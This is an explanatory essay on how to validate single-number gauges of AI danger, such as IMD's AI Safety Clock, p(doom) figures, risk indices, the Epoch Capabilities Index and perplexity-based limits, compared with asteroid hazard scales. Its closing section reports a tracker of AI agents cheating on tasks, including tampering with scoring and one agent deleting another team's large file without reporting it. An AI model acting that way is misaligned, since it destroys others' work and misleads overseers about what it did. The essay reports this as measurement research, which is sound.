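# Validating single-number gauges of AI risk

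## What single-number gauges of AI danger are and what they claim

A risk gauge is a single published figure meant to indicate how dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) is now or will become. The people who publish these figures mostly have large harms in mind, such as AI systems escaping human control, attacks or accidents that kill very many people, and, at the extreme, the end of humanity. Some gauges look like clocks, and others are percentages or scores out of 100. A gauge's reading is its value on a given date.

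Single-number gauges of AI risk are appealing largely because one number is easy to remember and to compare with last year's. Finding out whether the number is any good is harder. Anyone can test a thermometer in boiling water, but the catastrophes these gauges are about have not happened, and the worst of them would leave nobody alive to check the forecasts. Validation means checking whether a gauge measures or predicts what its makers say it does, so it has to start from their claims, which differ a good deal from one gauge to the next.

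### Four kinds of gauge

Experts set some gauges by judgement. The model for these is the Doomsday Clock, which covers threats to humanity in general. A board of experts sets it every year, most recently at 85 seconds to midnight (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight*, 2026). IMD, a Swiss business school, runs a similar clock for AI alone, the *AI Safety Clock*, which stands at 18 minutes to midnight.

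A stated probability looks more exact. People in the field call it p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Tim Harford's column *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) quotes two recent examples. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

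The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a more precisely worded gauge, the Automated AI Risk Outlook. Four AI models estimate the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population. In September 2026 their median estimate was 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 6% by the end of 2050. The institute's panel of human experts gave 2% by 2050 on a similar question. Readers need to know both the event and the deadline to interpret such a percentage. The same experts gave a 62% chance to an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

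A composite index combines several measurements, rescaled and weighted, into one score. For example, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit, runs AI models through six tests for risky behaviour. One test covers hazardous biology questions, and another measures how well a model resists attempts to trick it into ignoring its safeguards. According to *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, CAIS averages the six results into a Risk Index from 0 to 100, where lower means safer.

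Index points are not units of danger, though. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which covers a different Risk Index, reports that the highest value on record rose within a year by 17% for chemical risks and by 50% for loss of control. This does not mean that loss of control became 50% more likely. The Bureau of AI, a small publisher, goes further and converts its index into a projected date for the end of human control. *The AI Overlord Index, November 2026* (2026) puts the index at 40.5 out of 100, up 0.8 points in a month, and the date at December 2031. A month earlier, the projected date was November 2031. It moved later although the index rose, because the recent rise was smaller, so people following the index and people following the date would have drawn opposite conclusions.

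The simplest gauges use one measured quantity as a stand-in for danger. The security company Gray Swan gives AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) ordinary jobs and counts how often they cheat. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. The figure is 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026. IMD mentions another stand-in, from the EU's AI Act, which singles out general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (a computer's elementary calculations). Other people can repeat either measurement to check the figure, but that doesn't show whether the quantity rises and falls with the danger.

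An index with "safety" in its name may not be a risk gauge. The Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, grades AI companies on areas including governance, transparency and preparation for severe failures. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that none of the nine companies assessed in summer 2026 got better than a C+. The grades mostly measure companies' conduct, so the danger from AI could grow even if every grade improved.

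### The IMD AI Safety Clock

IMD launched its clock in September 2024 under Michael Wade, a professor of strategy who directs the school's centre for digital and AI transformation. The clock concerns "uncontrolled artificial general intelligence", by which IMD means autonomous AI systems that operate without human oversight and could cause significant harm. Midnight marks the point when such systems become dangerous to humanity. IMD (2024) called a three-minute move "a major bump", noting that the dial covers only the last hour of the day.

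Wade's team looks at three dimensions. Sophistication is how well AI reasons and solves problems, autonomy is how far it acts without human direction, and execution is its ability to act on the world, for instance through robots, weapons or power grids. According to IMD, the three reinforce one another, so even a highly sophisticated and autonomous system poses a limited risk as long as it cannot carry out its plans.

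In IMD's *AI on the brink* (2024), Wade wrote that the clock moves away from midnight each time meaningful guardrails come into place. Wade said the EU's AI Act had helped to move it back, while the California governor's veto of an AI safety bill had moved it forward. The team also assesses the safety policies that AI companies write for themselves. Each reading is therefore technical advance minus restraint, and the number alone does not show which of the two has changed.

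IMD's team uses a proprietary dashboard that monitors more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds, along with desk research and expert opinion. IMD's explanations of the method give no weights or formula, so people decide how many minutes a new model or law moves the clock.

IMD (2025) lists the first four readings, and IMD (2026) adds a fifth:

| Date | Minutes to midnight | Main reasons IMD gave |
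|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 29 | Rapid advances in language models, early signs of agents, little physical reach |
| December 2024 | 26 | Breakthroughs in agents, open-source models, closer ties between AI companies and the military |
| February 2025 | 24 | Cheap and powerful open models, more agents, heavy investment, US deregulation, companies' turn from safety to commerce |
| September 2025 | 20 | AI in weapons, agents across whole companies, stronger reasoning |
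| March 2026 | 18 | Four flagship models in 25 days, agents in mainstream software, the Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy |

Every move has been forward. In September 2025 IMD called the four-minute move the largest so far and wrote of an "accelerating pace of risk escalation". But nearly seven months had passed since the previous reading, much longer than the earlier gaps, and the monthly pace had slowed. The hand advanced by about a minute a month up to February 2025, roughly 0.6 of a minute a month from then to September, and a third of a minute a month from then to March 2026. Someone who read the clock as a countdown could reach midnight in autumn 2027 by extending the earliest pace, or in autumn 2030 by extending the latest. IMD makes no such projection, and it doesn't say that a minute at 23:31 represents the same increase in risk as a minute at 23:42.

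In December 2026 the clock still stands at 18 minutes, its longest period without a change. Outsiders cannot tell whether the team has reviewed the setting and kept it or has not reviewed it. In March IMD wrote that the next move would depend less on another powerful model than on certain thresholds. It named agents that run continuously across organisations with minimal human oversight, and models that plan over longer periods or coordinate with other AI systems. It did not say how anyone would measure these.

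IMD's claims for the clock vary. In its answers to common questions, IMD says "We do not claim to predict uncontrolled AGI" and likens prediction to a bet on a lottery that may not have a ticket. It later called the clock "a metaphorical risk gauge" and a signal of trends. Wade claimed more in an October 2024 essay for TIME, describing the 29 minutes as "a measure of just how close we are" to the tipping point. Wade wrote that humanity was "about halfway there" (31 of the dial's 60 minutes had gone) and that the warning was based on "hard data".

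### Calibration, discrimination and agreement with experts

Even if IMD predicts nothing, there may still be something to validate, because a gauge can be right or wrong in more than one way, as rain forecasts show.

Suppose it rains in a town on 20 days out of 100, and four people each announce a chance of rain every morning. Anna says 20% every day. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, so hers is perfect. But her forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella, because it never changes.

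Ben says 90% before every wet day and 60% before every dry one. His discrimination, meaning his ability to give higher readings before events than at other times, is perfect. But his percentages are badly off, because it never rains on the 80 days when he says 60%. Carla says 80% on 20 days, 16 of which are wet, and 5% on the other 80, four of which are wet. She is well calibrated and also discriminates, though less well than Ben.

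Dan repeats the television forecaster's prediction every day, so he always agrees with expert opinion. The town can't use that agreement to judge how well he predicts rain until someone has checked the forecaster's predictions against the weather.

Calibration can test a percentage such as the 6% in the Automated AI Risk Outlook, but only over many questions, because a single event either happens or does not. As Harford retells it, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's method for holding forecasters to account is to tie each forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Harford calls waiting "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is the death of everyone.

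Calibration does not apply to the IMD clock, because a reading of eighteen minutes to midnight is not a probability that can be compared with an observed frequency. The clock could still discriminate between higher and lower risk. IMD says that the risk is higher the closer the hand is to midnight, and a claim about order can be tested with minutes as well as with percentages. If the claim holds, serious harm from AI should be more common after readings closer to midnight than after readings further from it. However, the test is weak because there are only five readings and they all move in one direction. Spending on AI and many other things have grown over the same period, and any of them would match a rising count of harms about as well as the clock does. The test would be far more informative if the hand sometimes moved away from midnight.

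Agreement with experts would do little to validate IMD's gauge. The team already analyses expert opinions to produce its reading, so some agreement is to be expected. IMD also concedes that "few, if any, true experts exist" on the risks of artificial general intelligence.

Two other checks don't require a catastrophe. First, a second team could work from the same dashboard without knowing IMD's answer, to see whether it arrives within a minute or two of the published time. If its answer were ten minutes away, the reading would depend more on who set it than on the state of AI. Second, one could check whether the clock's hand follows IMD's own rule about regulation. In March 2026 IMD reported that enforcement of the EU's AI Act had begun, along with American moves in the opposite direction, and moved the clock two minutes forward overall. Without a breakdown of that change, nobody outside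 IMD can tell whether the European law affected it.

### Informing and drawing attention

People publish forecasts for several reasons, and accuracy matters more for some than for others. Harford lists small talk, attention and reputation, and then better decisions, the reason most people would name first.

A change in the reading of a gauge meant to inform should give readers reason to change what they believe or do. The Automated AI Risk Outlook is one such gauge, since the Forecasting Research Institute offers the Outlook's forecasts as a possible input to the debate over how large the risk is. Readers can fairly expect discrimination from such a gauge, and calibration too if it is expressed in probabilities. Even a gauge that meets these standards may not be useful enough. Harford describes planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast world demand for computing power.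 Their forecast might have been perfectly accurate, but they had not considered whether the demand would be for mainframes or for laptops and game consoles, which was what the company needed to know.

A gauge meant to draw attention is fairly tested by whether its intended audience noticed it, understood it and acted on it. A survey could show whether readers take "18 minutes to midnight" for time remaining, a probability or a figure of speech. It would be unreasonable to expect a symbol to be calibrated, but anyone who defends a gauge on those grounds cannot also cite a move of the clock's hand as evidence that the danger has grown.

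IMD wants both. It took the clock to the mainstream media to "maximise impact and raise awareness", and it hopes the numbers will start discussions. A good survey would be the right test of whether the clock has these effects, and I know of no reason IMD could not run one.

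## Stating the outcome a reading refers to

Nobody can check a reading without knowing what would make it wrong, so the first step is to rewrite it as a claim about an outcome. An outcome is an event defined clearly enough for outsiders to agree whether it happened. Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade is closer to such a claim than most, because it specifies an event and a deadline. But "more than 10%" fits both 11% and 95%, and the estimate leaves several other details undefined.

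### From a reading to a claim

The event a reading refers to is often vague. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes "doom" as a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe, from people using AI as a weapon to systems escaping human control. Longer phrases can be vague too. Benthall (2026) takes the title of *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* from the AI researcher Samuel Marks and asks which outcomes are similarly bad to extinction.

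The choice of event can greatly change one person's figure. Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, notes that Hubinger previously put the "chance of existential risk from AI" at around 80%. In this field, existential risk includes extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects, such as a future in which people survive but have no say in what happens. Hubinger could hold that view alongside a later, lower estimate for a different event, but someone who filed both figures under P(doom) might think Hubinger had become much more optimistic.

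The stated outcome should specify how far AI must have caused the event. Suppose a group uses a chatbot to help it make a pathogen, and the outbreak kills two million people. If the rule is only that someone used AI along the way, the outbreak counts. If the rule is that the deaths would not have happened without AI, the answer depends on how much the chatbot helped. If AI must have acted against the wishes of the people running it, the outbreak doesn't count. As AI spreads through ordinary work, more events will meet the first rule, even where AI makes no difference. The second rule is closest to what most people mean by a cause, but someone has to judge what would have happened without AI.

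The horizon, the period in which the outcome would have to happen, needs a start date and an end date. Writers can easily misstate these dates when they repeat an estimate. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but a few lines later changes it to "by 2030", which removes more than half of the period.

A probability also depends on what people do in the meantime. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* lists objections by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk. His first is that one wants "action-conditional doom", the probability given a particular course of action. Without that condition, two people who both say 20% appear to agree, even if one expects strict regulation and the other expects none.

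Finally, someone has to decide whether the event happened, and on what evidence. Confirmed deaths and estimated excess deaths can differ severalfold for the same epidemic. If the event is extinction, no one would be left to record it, so a forecaster who always says 0% will have the best recorded score, whatever the true risk was.

A claim that specifies all this might read: "Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2036, one event or chain of linked events kills at least a million people within twelve months. A panel that the gauge's publisher names in advance finds, by majority, that the deaths would probably not have happened without an AI system. This forecast is void if governments add major new restrictions on AI before the event." People who disagree completely about AI could still agree on whether that came true.

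### What Dario Amodei's 25% refers to

One of the most repeated figures falls well short of this. In September 2025 Jim VandeHei, a co-founder of Axios, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a "(p)doom number". According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), Amodei replied "I really hate that term" and gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". The quoted words include no deadline and no mention of extinction. The two figures also add up to 100%, which leaves no room for an outcome in between.

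News outlets filled in the event in different ways. The Axios report explained P(doom) as the probability that things go wrong with AI, "specifically that it destroys humanity". Windows Central wrote of a 25% chance of "AI dooming us all". TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* interpreted the words as covering threats to societal systems and badly misused AI as well as existential risks. A year later Axios quoted the phrase accurately, but placed it directly after other people's estimates of the chance of human extinction. Amodei may well have had extinction partly in mind, since the question was about P(doom), but the figure cannot be scored as a 25% chance of extinction because he did not specify that outcome.

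### Putting different horizons on one scale

The missing deadline matters as much as the missing event. To compare readings with different horizons, one can convert each into a hazard rate, the risk per unit of time given that the event has not yet happened. If the hazard rate is a constant h per year, the probability p that the event happens within t years is

p = 1 − exp(−ht)

The formula comes from dividing the t years into n short stretches. The chance of getting through one stretch without the event is about 1 − ht/n, so the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − ht/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−ht) as the stretches get shorter. The probability of the event is therefore p = 1 − exp(−ht), which rearranges to h = −ln(1 − p)/t.

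Take a 25% chance over 30 years and a 10% chance over 10 years:

- 25% over 30 years: h = −ln(0.75)/30 = 0.288/30, or about 0.96% a year.
- 10% over 10 years: h = −ln(0.90)/10 = 0.105/10, or about 1.05% a year.

The 10% is slightly more alarming, because the same hazard continued for 30 years would add up to 27%, compared with 25%. Dividing 25% by 30 gives 0.83% a year, which is too low because the risk in each later year applies only if the catastrophe has not already happened.

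If the 25% is Amodei's, the 30-year horizon is only an assumption. The same 25% would mean 2.9% a year over 10 years, or 0.29% a year over a century. Shendruk's slip also changes the annual rate, because a 10% chance by the end of 2030, counted from September 2026, is about 2.4% a year, more than twice the rate implied by Hubinger's own wording.

Assuming a constant hazard is convenient but probably wrong for AI. The Automated AI Risk Outlook's median readings of 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 6% by the end of 2050 imply a hazard of about 0.11% a year through 2030 and 0.29% a year over the following two decades. Extending the first rate to the end of 2050 would give 2.6% instead of 6%.

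A hazard rate is also hard to estimate for an event that has never happened. An essay in The Conversation (2015) puts the chance of nuclear war at 1.4% a year. This figure comes from treating every yearly probability as equally likely in 1945 and then counting 70 years without a nuclear war, which gives 1/(70 + 2). The 95% interval runs from 0.036% to 5.1% a year, or from 1% to 79% over 30 years. According to the essay, the 1.4% looks exact but depends on suspect assumptions, since human decisions change the risk over time.

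### How the definition moves the number

The formula cannot make different events comparable, and the events here often differ much more. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a study using the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and then revise. In three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks, each rating the severity of those within their own expertise. They gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations and governments added no new safeguards.

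The definition of "catastrophic" had several alternatives. More than a million deaths would do, or more than $100 billion of financial loss, or harm to something intangible on the scale of a whole civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. Stricter definitions go with much lower figures:

| Who gave the estimate | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion lost or comparable intangible harm, from dangerous AI capabilities | Late 2030 | 21.5% |
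| Forecasting tournaments | About 800 million deaths | 2030 | 0.01–0.35% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | 2050 | 62% |
| The same panel | Death of at least a tenth of humanity | 2050 | 2% |

Saeri and colleagues attribute the gap between their results and the tournaments' to their more lenient threshold. The threshold surely explains part of the gap, but the respondents were also different. The last two rows make a better comparison because the same panel gave both answers, which still differ by a factor of 31.

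If a definition of catastrophe lists alternatives joined by "or", an event has to meet only the easiest one. A threshold of a million deaths or $100 billion in damage equates one death with $100,000. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage and killed fewer than 2,000 people. An expert who expects one very expensive cyberattack can therefore give a high probability of catastrophe without expecting many deaths. Saeri and colleagues concede that their anchors may not be equivalent, that experts may have concentrated on different kinds of harm, and that small changes in wording could move a risk across the 10% line.

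The chance that at least one of the 18 risks rated at 10% or more comes true depends on how they are correlated, so catastrophe is not necessarily near-certain. If each risk were exactly 10%, that chance would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%, if they were independent, and 10% if they could only come true together. The researchers did not ask for this probability, and they think the outcomes are probably correlated. Some of the risks also overlap. For example, an AI system that helps to make a bioweapon fits under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks".

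When the experts answered the same question again, this time assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective" safeguards, their figure for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%. The brief wording of that condition left each expert to imagine a different set of policies.

### The argument over P(doom)

In the October 2026 column, Harford treats P(doom) as a made-up number used as a substitute for hard thinking. A prophet who says that the economy of Ruritania "may soon be facing a currency crisis" sounds authoritative, but has not defined a crisis or set a date. P(doom) often has the same faults. Harford accepts that forecasts can be useful where data are plentiful, as with weather and traffic, but thinks accurate ones are unlikely in many other cases. He also complains that talk of AI doom crowds out other dangers, such as nuclear war and pandemics, and doubts that the "ritual exchange" of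 estimates is a good way to start serious conversations about regulating AI.

Other critics object more to the impression the figures give. Wright points out that no one has a formula for the odds of an AI apocalypse and says that percentages make hunches seem objective. Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, calls some forecasts of AI doom "design documents, not forecasts", saying that they draw on the plans of the companies building the technology.

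Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, which predates Harford's column, offers the best reply. It starts from people's need to express degrees of doubt about events that happen only once. An engineer who calls a Mars landing before 2050 unlikely could mean 5% or 25%, and a space agency might act differently on each. Banning the number would only make the engineer less clear. Giving a percentage also isn't a claim of expertise. A fair coin and a coin with an unknown bias both have a 50% chance of heads, although we know far more about the first. Listeners can ask how much evidence supports a number.

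The essay's other main argument is practical. Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters, gives figures such as 17% for the impeachment of a president, and about 17% of the events it gives that figure happen. People making decisions would do better with these figures than with random ones, so denying that the figures are probabilities seems perverse.

This answers the complaint that a one-off event cannot have a probability. But it doesn't justify P(doom) as people commonly use it, because Samotsvety's record consists of questions with definite answers, and an undefined, undated "doom" could never be added to it. Definitions also affect what probability complete ignorance implies. According to the essay, someone who knew nothing should put the chance that AI can destroy the world at 50%. But if the future is divided into extinction, survival without control and survival with control, the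 same ignorance suggests a one-third chance for each.

Leaving listeners to ask where a number came from can also mislead them. *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* (Valentine, 2026) argues that the public is used to hearing probabilities from experts who followed a known procedure, as with rain forecasts and the odds in surgery. A client whose financial adviser gave a 0.05% chance of ruin, and later admitted to having guessed, would feel misled even if the guess was sincere. The forecaster can avoid this by saying in one sentence where the number came from.

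### Ordinal and probability scales

Some gauges, such as IMD's clock, use an ordinal scale instead of probabilities. The numbers on an ordinal scale only give an order, so level 4 is worse than level 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, and the step from 2 to 3 may differ in size from the step from 3 to 4. On a probability scale, 10% is twice 5%, and one can multiply a probability by a loss to get an expected loss. The Conversation essay describes the Doomsday Clock as a measure of its keepers' "strong feeling of urgency".

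Averages are risky on ordinal scales. Saeri and colleagues' experts also rated severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), where "substantial" physical harm meant 1 to 99 casualties and "severe" harm ran up to a million deaths. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and competitive races between developers all have a mean severity of 3.49, but their chances of catastrophe are 21.5%, 21.0% and 16.6%. The mean alone doesn't show the lower chance for competitive races.

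An ordinal scale can still have a precise meaning if its makers publish the rules for each level. The Torino scale, which MIT astronomers created in 1999, rates the danger from an asteroid or comet from 0 to 10. The level depends on the chance of a collision and the energy it would release, as The Planetary Society's *How astronomers rank dangerous asteroids (and what that means for you)* explains. Richard Binzel, who developed the scale, told Smithsonian magazine that an object less than about 100 metres across drops to level 0 once its chance of hitting Earth is below 1 in 1,000. The paper that introduced the scale, *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale*, recommended that astronomers report the level "inseparably with the date of close encounter", so readers know when the possible collision would happen.

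Low readings frightened people even though the rules were clear. *Impact risk scale revised* (Adler, 2005) reports that astronomers modified the scale after five years of controversial warnings about unlikely collisions. The new version, Binzel told Rayl (2005), emphasised that further tracking would almost always lower an object's reading to 0.

### The Palermo formula and asteroid 2024 YR4

Specialists also use the Palermo scale, which Steven Chesley and colleagues including Milani, Valsecchi and Yeomans proposed in 2002. It compares a possible impact with the ordinary background risk:

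PS = log₁₀ R, where R = PI / (fB × DT) and fB = 0.03 × E^(−4/5)

PI is the probability of the impact, DT is the number of years until it might happen, and E is its energy in megatons of TNT. The background frequency fB is the yearly chance of any impact at least that energetic. For small probabilities, PI/DT is close to a hazard rate, so R is roughly the ratio of two hazard rates. A scale value of 0 means the object is as dangerous as the background, +2 means it is a hundred times as dangerous, and −2 means it is a hundredth as dangerous.

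Astronomers used both scales to rate asteroid 2024 YR4. After discovering it in December 2024, they found that it might hit Earth on 22 December 2032. NASA's estimate of the impact probability reached 3.1% on 18 February 2025, the highest it had recorded for an object of that size or larger, according to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025). The estimate fell to 1.5% the next day, then to 0.28% and eventually to 0.004%. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) gives the agency's own peak as 2.8%, also on 18 February. The asteroid's Torino rating fell from 3 to 0.

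The peak looks less dramatic on the Palermo scale. If the impact energy is 8 megatons, which is reasonable for a stony object about 55 metres wide, then fB is 0.03 × 8^(−4/5), or about 0.57% a year, and the background risk over the remaining 7.8 years is about 4.5%. Dividing 3.1% by 4.5% gives an R of about 0.7 and a Palermo value of about −0.16. Even at its peak, the risk from 2024 YR4 was lower than the combined risk from all the other objects that might have hit Earth with at least the same energy by then. At an impact probability of 0.004%, the Palermo value is about −3.

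The rise before the fall was also normal. If the asteroid's possible positions on the day form a strip 100 Earths long, with Earth somewhere inside it, the chance of a hit is about 1%. Better observations shorten the strip to 32 Earths, and if Earth is still inside, the chance rises to about 3%. A few more nights of observations may show that the strip misses Earth, and the chance drops to almost nothing. A miss is consistent with the 3.1% reading, because if that figure was right, about 97 out of 100 asteroids with the same reading will miss.

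The publisher of an AI gauge could easily copy much of this by attaching a date to every reading, publishing the thresholds and giving a baseline. One possible baseline is the Automated AI Risk Outlook's figure for a catastrophe from any cause by 2050, which Harford gives as 8.5%. But NASA and ESA calculated their figures of 3.1% and 2.8% from telescope observations, using agreed laws of motion. Nobody has an equivalent for AI, so the makers of a gauge have to decide what to measure.

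## Choosing the inputs

An input is a measured quantity or a judgement that goes into a gauge. Publishers tend to pick inputs that are easy to collect, such as test scores, news reports or the text of new laws. But such inputs can have little to do with the outcome, so publishers should test each one before they use it.

### Five tests for an input

Most importantly, an input should have a causal link to the outcome. Someone should be able to explain, step by step, why a change in the input makes the outcome more or less likely. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) points out that AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do, but capability is only the source of a risk. The harm also depends on who wants to attack, whom they target and whether each step of the attack works. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson,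 Raman et al., 2026) notes that engineers can specify the ways a nuclear plant might fail, but nobody can do the same for general-purpose AI because it works in such open-ended settings.

The measurement also has to be available before the outcome. A figure for June that comes out in December cannot be used as a warning in July. Anyone who checks an input against past events should therefore use the figures people had at the time, without later corrections.

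An input should be able to both rise and fall. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly get above 93% without cheating. A gauge that relied on MMLU would have risen steeply until 2023 and then almost stopped, although AI kept improving. Some counts can never fall, such as the number of models ever trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

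An input's definition has to stay the same, or the reading will change when the danger has not. Finally, the companies or governments an input describes should not be able to improve it easily without reducing the danger.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

More capable AI can do more damage, whether it acts alone or in the wrong hands, so capability is an obvious candidate for an input. Epoch AI's *Overview* explains that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, to put general capability on one scale. Models don't all need results on the same tests. If one model has results on tests A and B and another has results on B and C, their results on B link A and C.

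The calculation comes from educational testing, where students often sit different exams:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. In its *Methodology*, the research organisation Epoch AI compares two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ECI of 130 and GPT-5 has an ECI of 150.

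The ECI has no maximum, so it can keep rising after models have mastered an exam like MMLU, as long as someone keeps writing harder tests. Epoch AI refits the whole scale when new results come in, which can slightly change the values of old models, and it may also revise the two fixed points. A publisher who uses the ECI should therefore save the values used for each reading. Developers can also train their models for particular benchmarks or report only flattering results. Epoch AI reduces the effect of selective reporting by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards.

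The ECI's link to danger is its weakest part. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get a low ECI even if they are very capable in their field, so a model that excelled only at designing pathogens might look harmless. It is also unclear how much danger each point adds. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the length of tasks models could complete, as measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. Nobody has shown that danger grows in proportion to task length, but if it did, the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would represent four doublings, or 16 times the danger.

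*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, suggests checking the trend for sudden accelerations, which requires no such conversion. An acceleration could be a sign that AI has begun to automate AI research.

### Perplexity and Anthropic's objections

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed a different measure of capability. Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of writing. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as coding and receives rewards for good results. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text after pretraining, and lower values are better. The model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to each piece of text that actually came next, and its perplexity is exp(loss). A model that always gave the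 correct next word a 25% chance would have a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing between four equally likely words.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that most AI techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict. He also published OpenAI's loss figures, which AI companies rarely disclose. Under the proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone.

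Perplexity has advantages as an input. A company can calculate it before releasing a model, and no expert has to judge how impressive the model is. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called loss "an excellent research tool" in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and published Anthropic's figures, but he had three objections to basing a limit on it.

One is that loss misses whatever models learn in reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures for four OpenAI models, with their capability on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI:

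| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, capability rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o3, the more capable model. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but not an upper one. In a risk gauge, a falling loss would therefore be a reason for concern, but a steady loss would not be reassuring. thezvi (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so a gauge based on OpenAI's loss would have barely moved during the years when reasoning models arrived.

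Ivanov estimated the size of the gap in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity, the ECI rose 52% as fast as it did among the best open models overall (95% interval: 35% to 75%). If the best models gained 10 points a year, models under a perplexity cap could still gain about five. Ivanov is unsure whether this would hold for the leading closed models.

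Kaplan also considers loss easy to game. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, he argues that developers could change their training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. They could then avoid a limit while giving up almost nothing. Outsiders would find this hard to detect because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. thezvi points out that even the way a developer splits text into pieces affects the result.

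Kaplan's remaining objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this stage may carry a greater risk of producing models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Under such a cap, the gauge's reading could stay level while the risk grew.

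Kaplan works for one of OpenAI's main competitors, but the objection about missed capability rests largely on OpenAI's own loss figures, and Ivanov found a similar pattern in open models. There is less evidence for the prediction about how companies would respond.

Kaplan would also track capability after all training, models' ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last two are more directly connected to loss of control, but only the companies can measure them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, and a plan for outside evaluators to verify such figures. Outsiders' estimates can be far off. Faisal reports that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations in training, far less than outsiders had assumed.

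### How often models cheat

Behaviour measures concern what models tend to do, which can differ from what they are able to do. One example is the cheating rate in Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the tracker's 25 scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary to reach the goal both count as cheating. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

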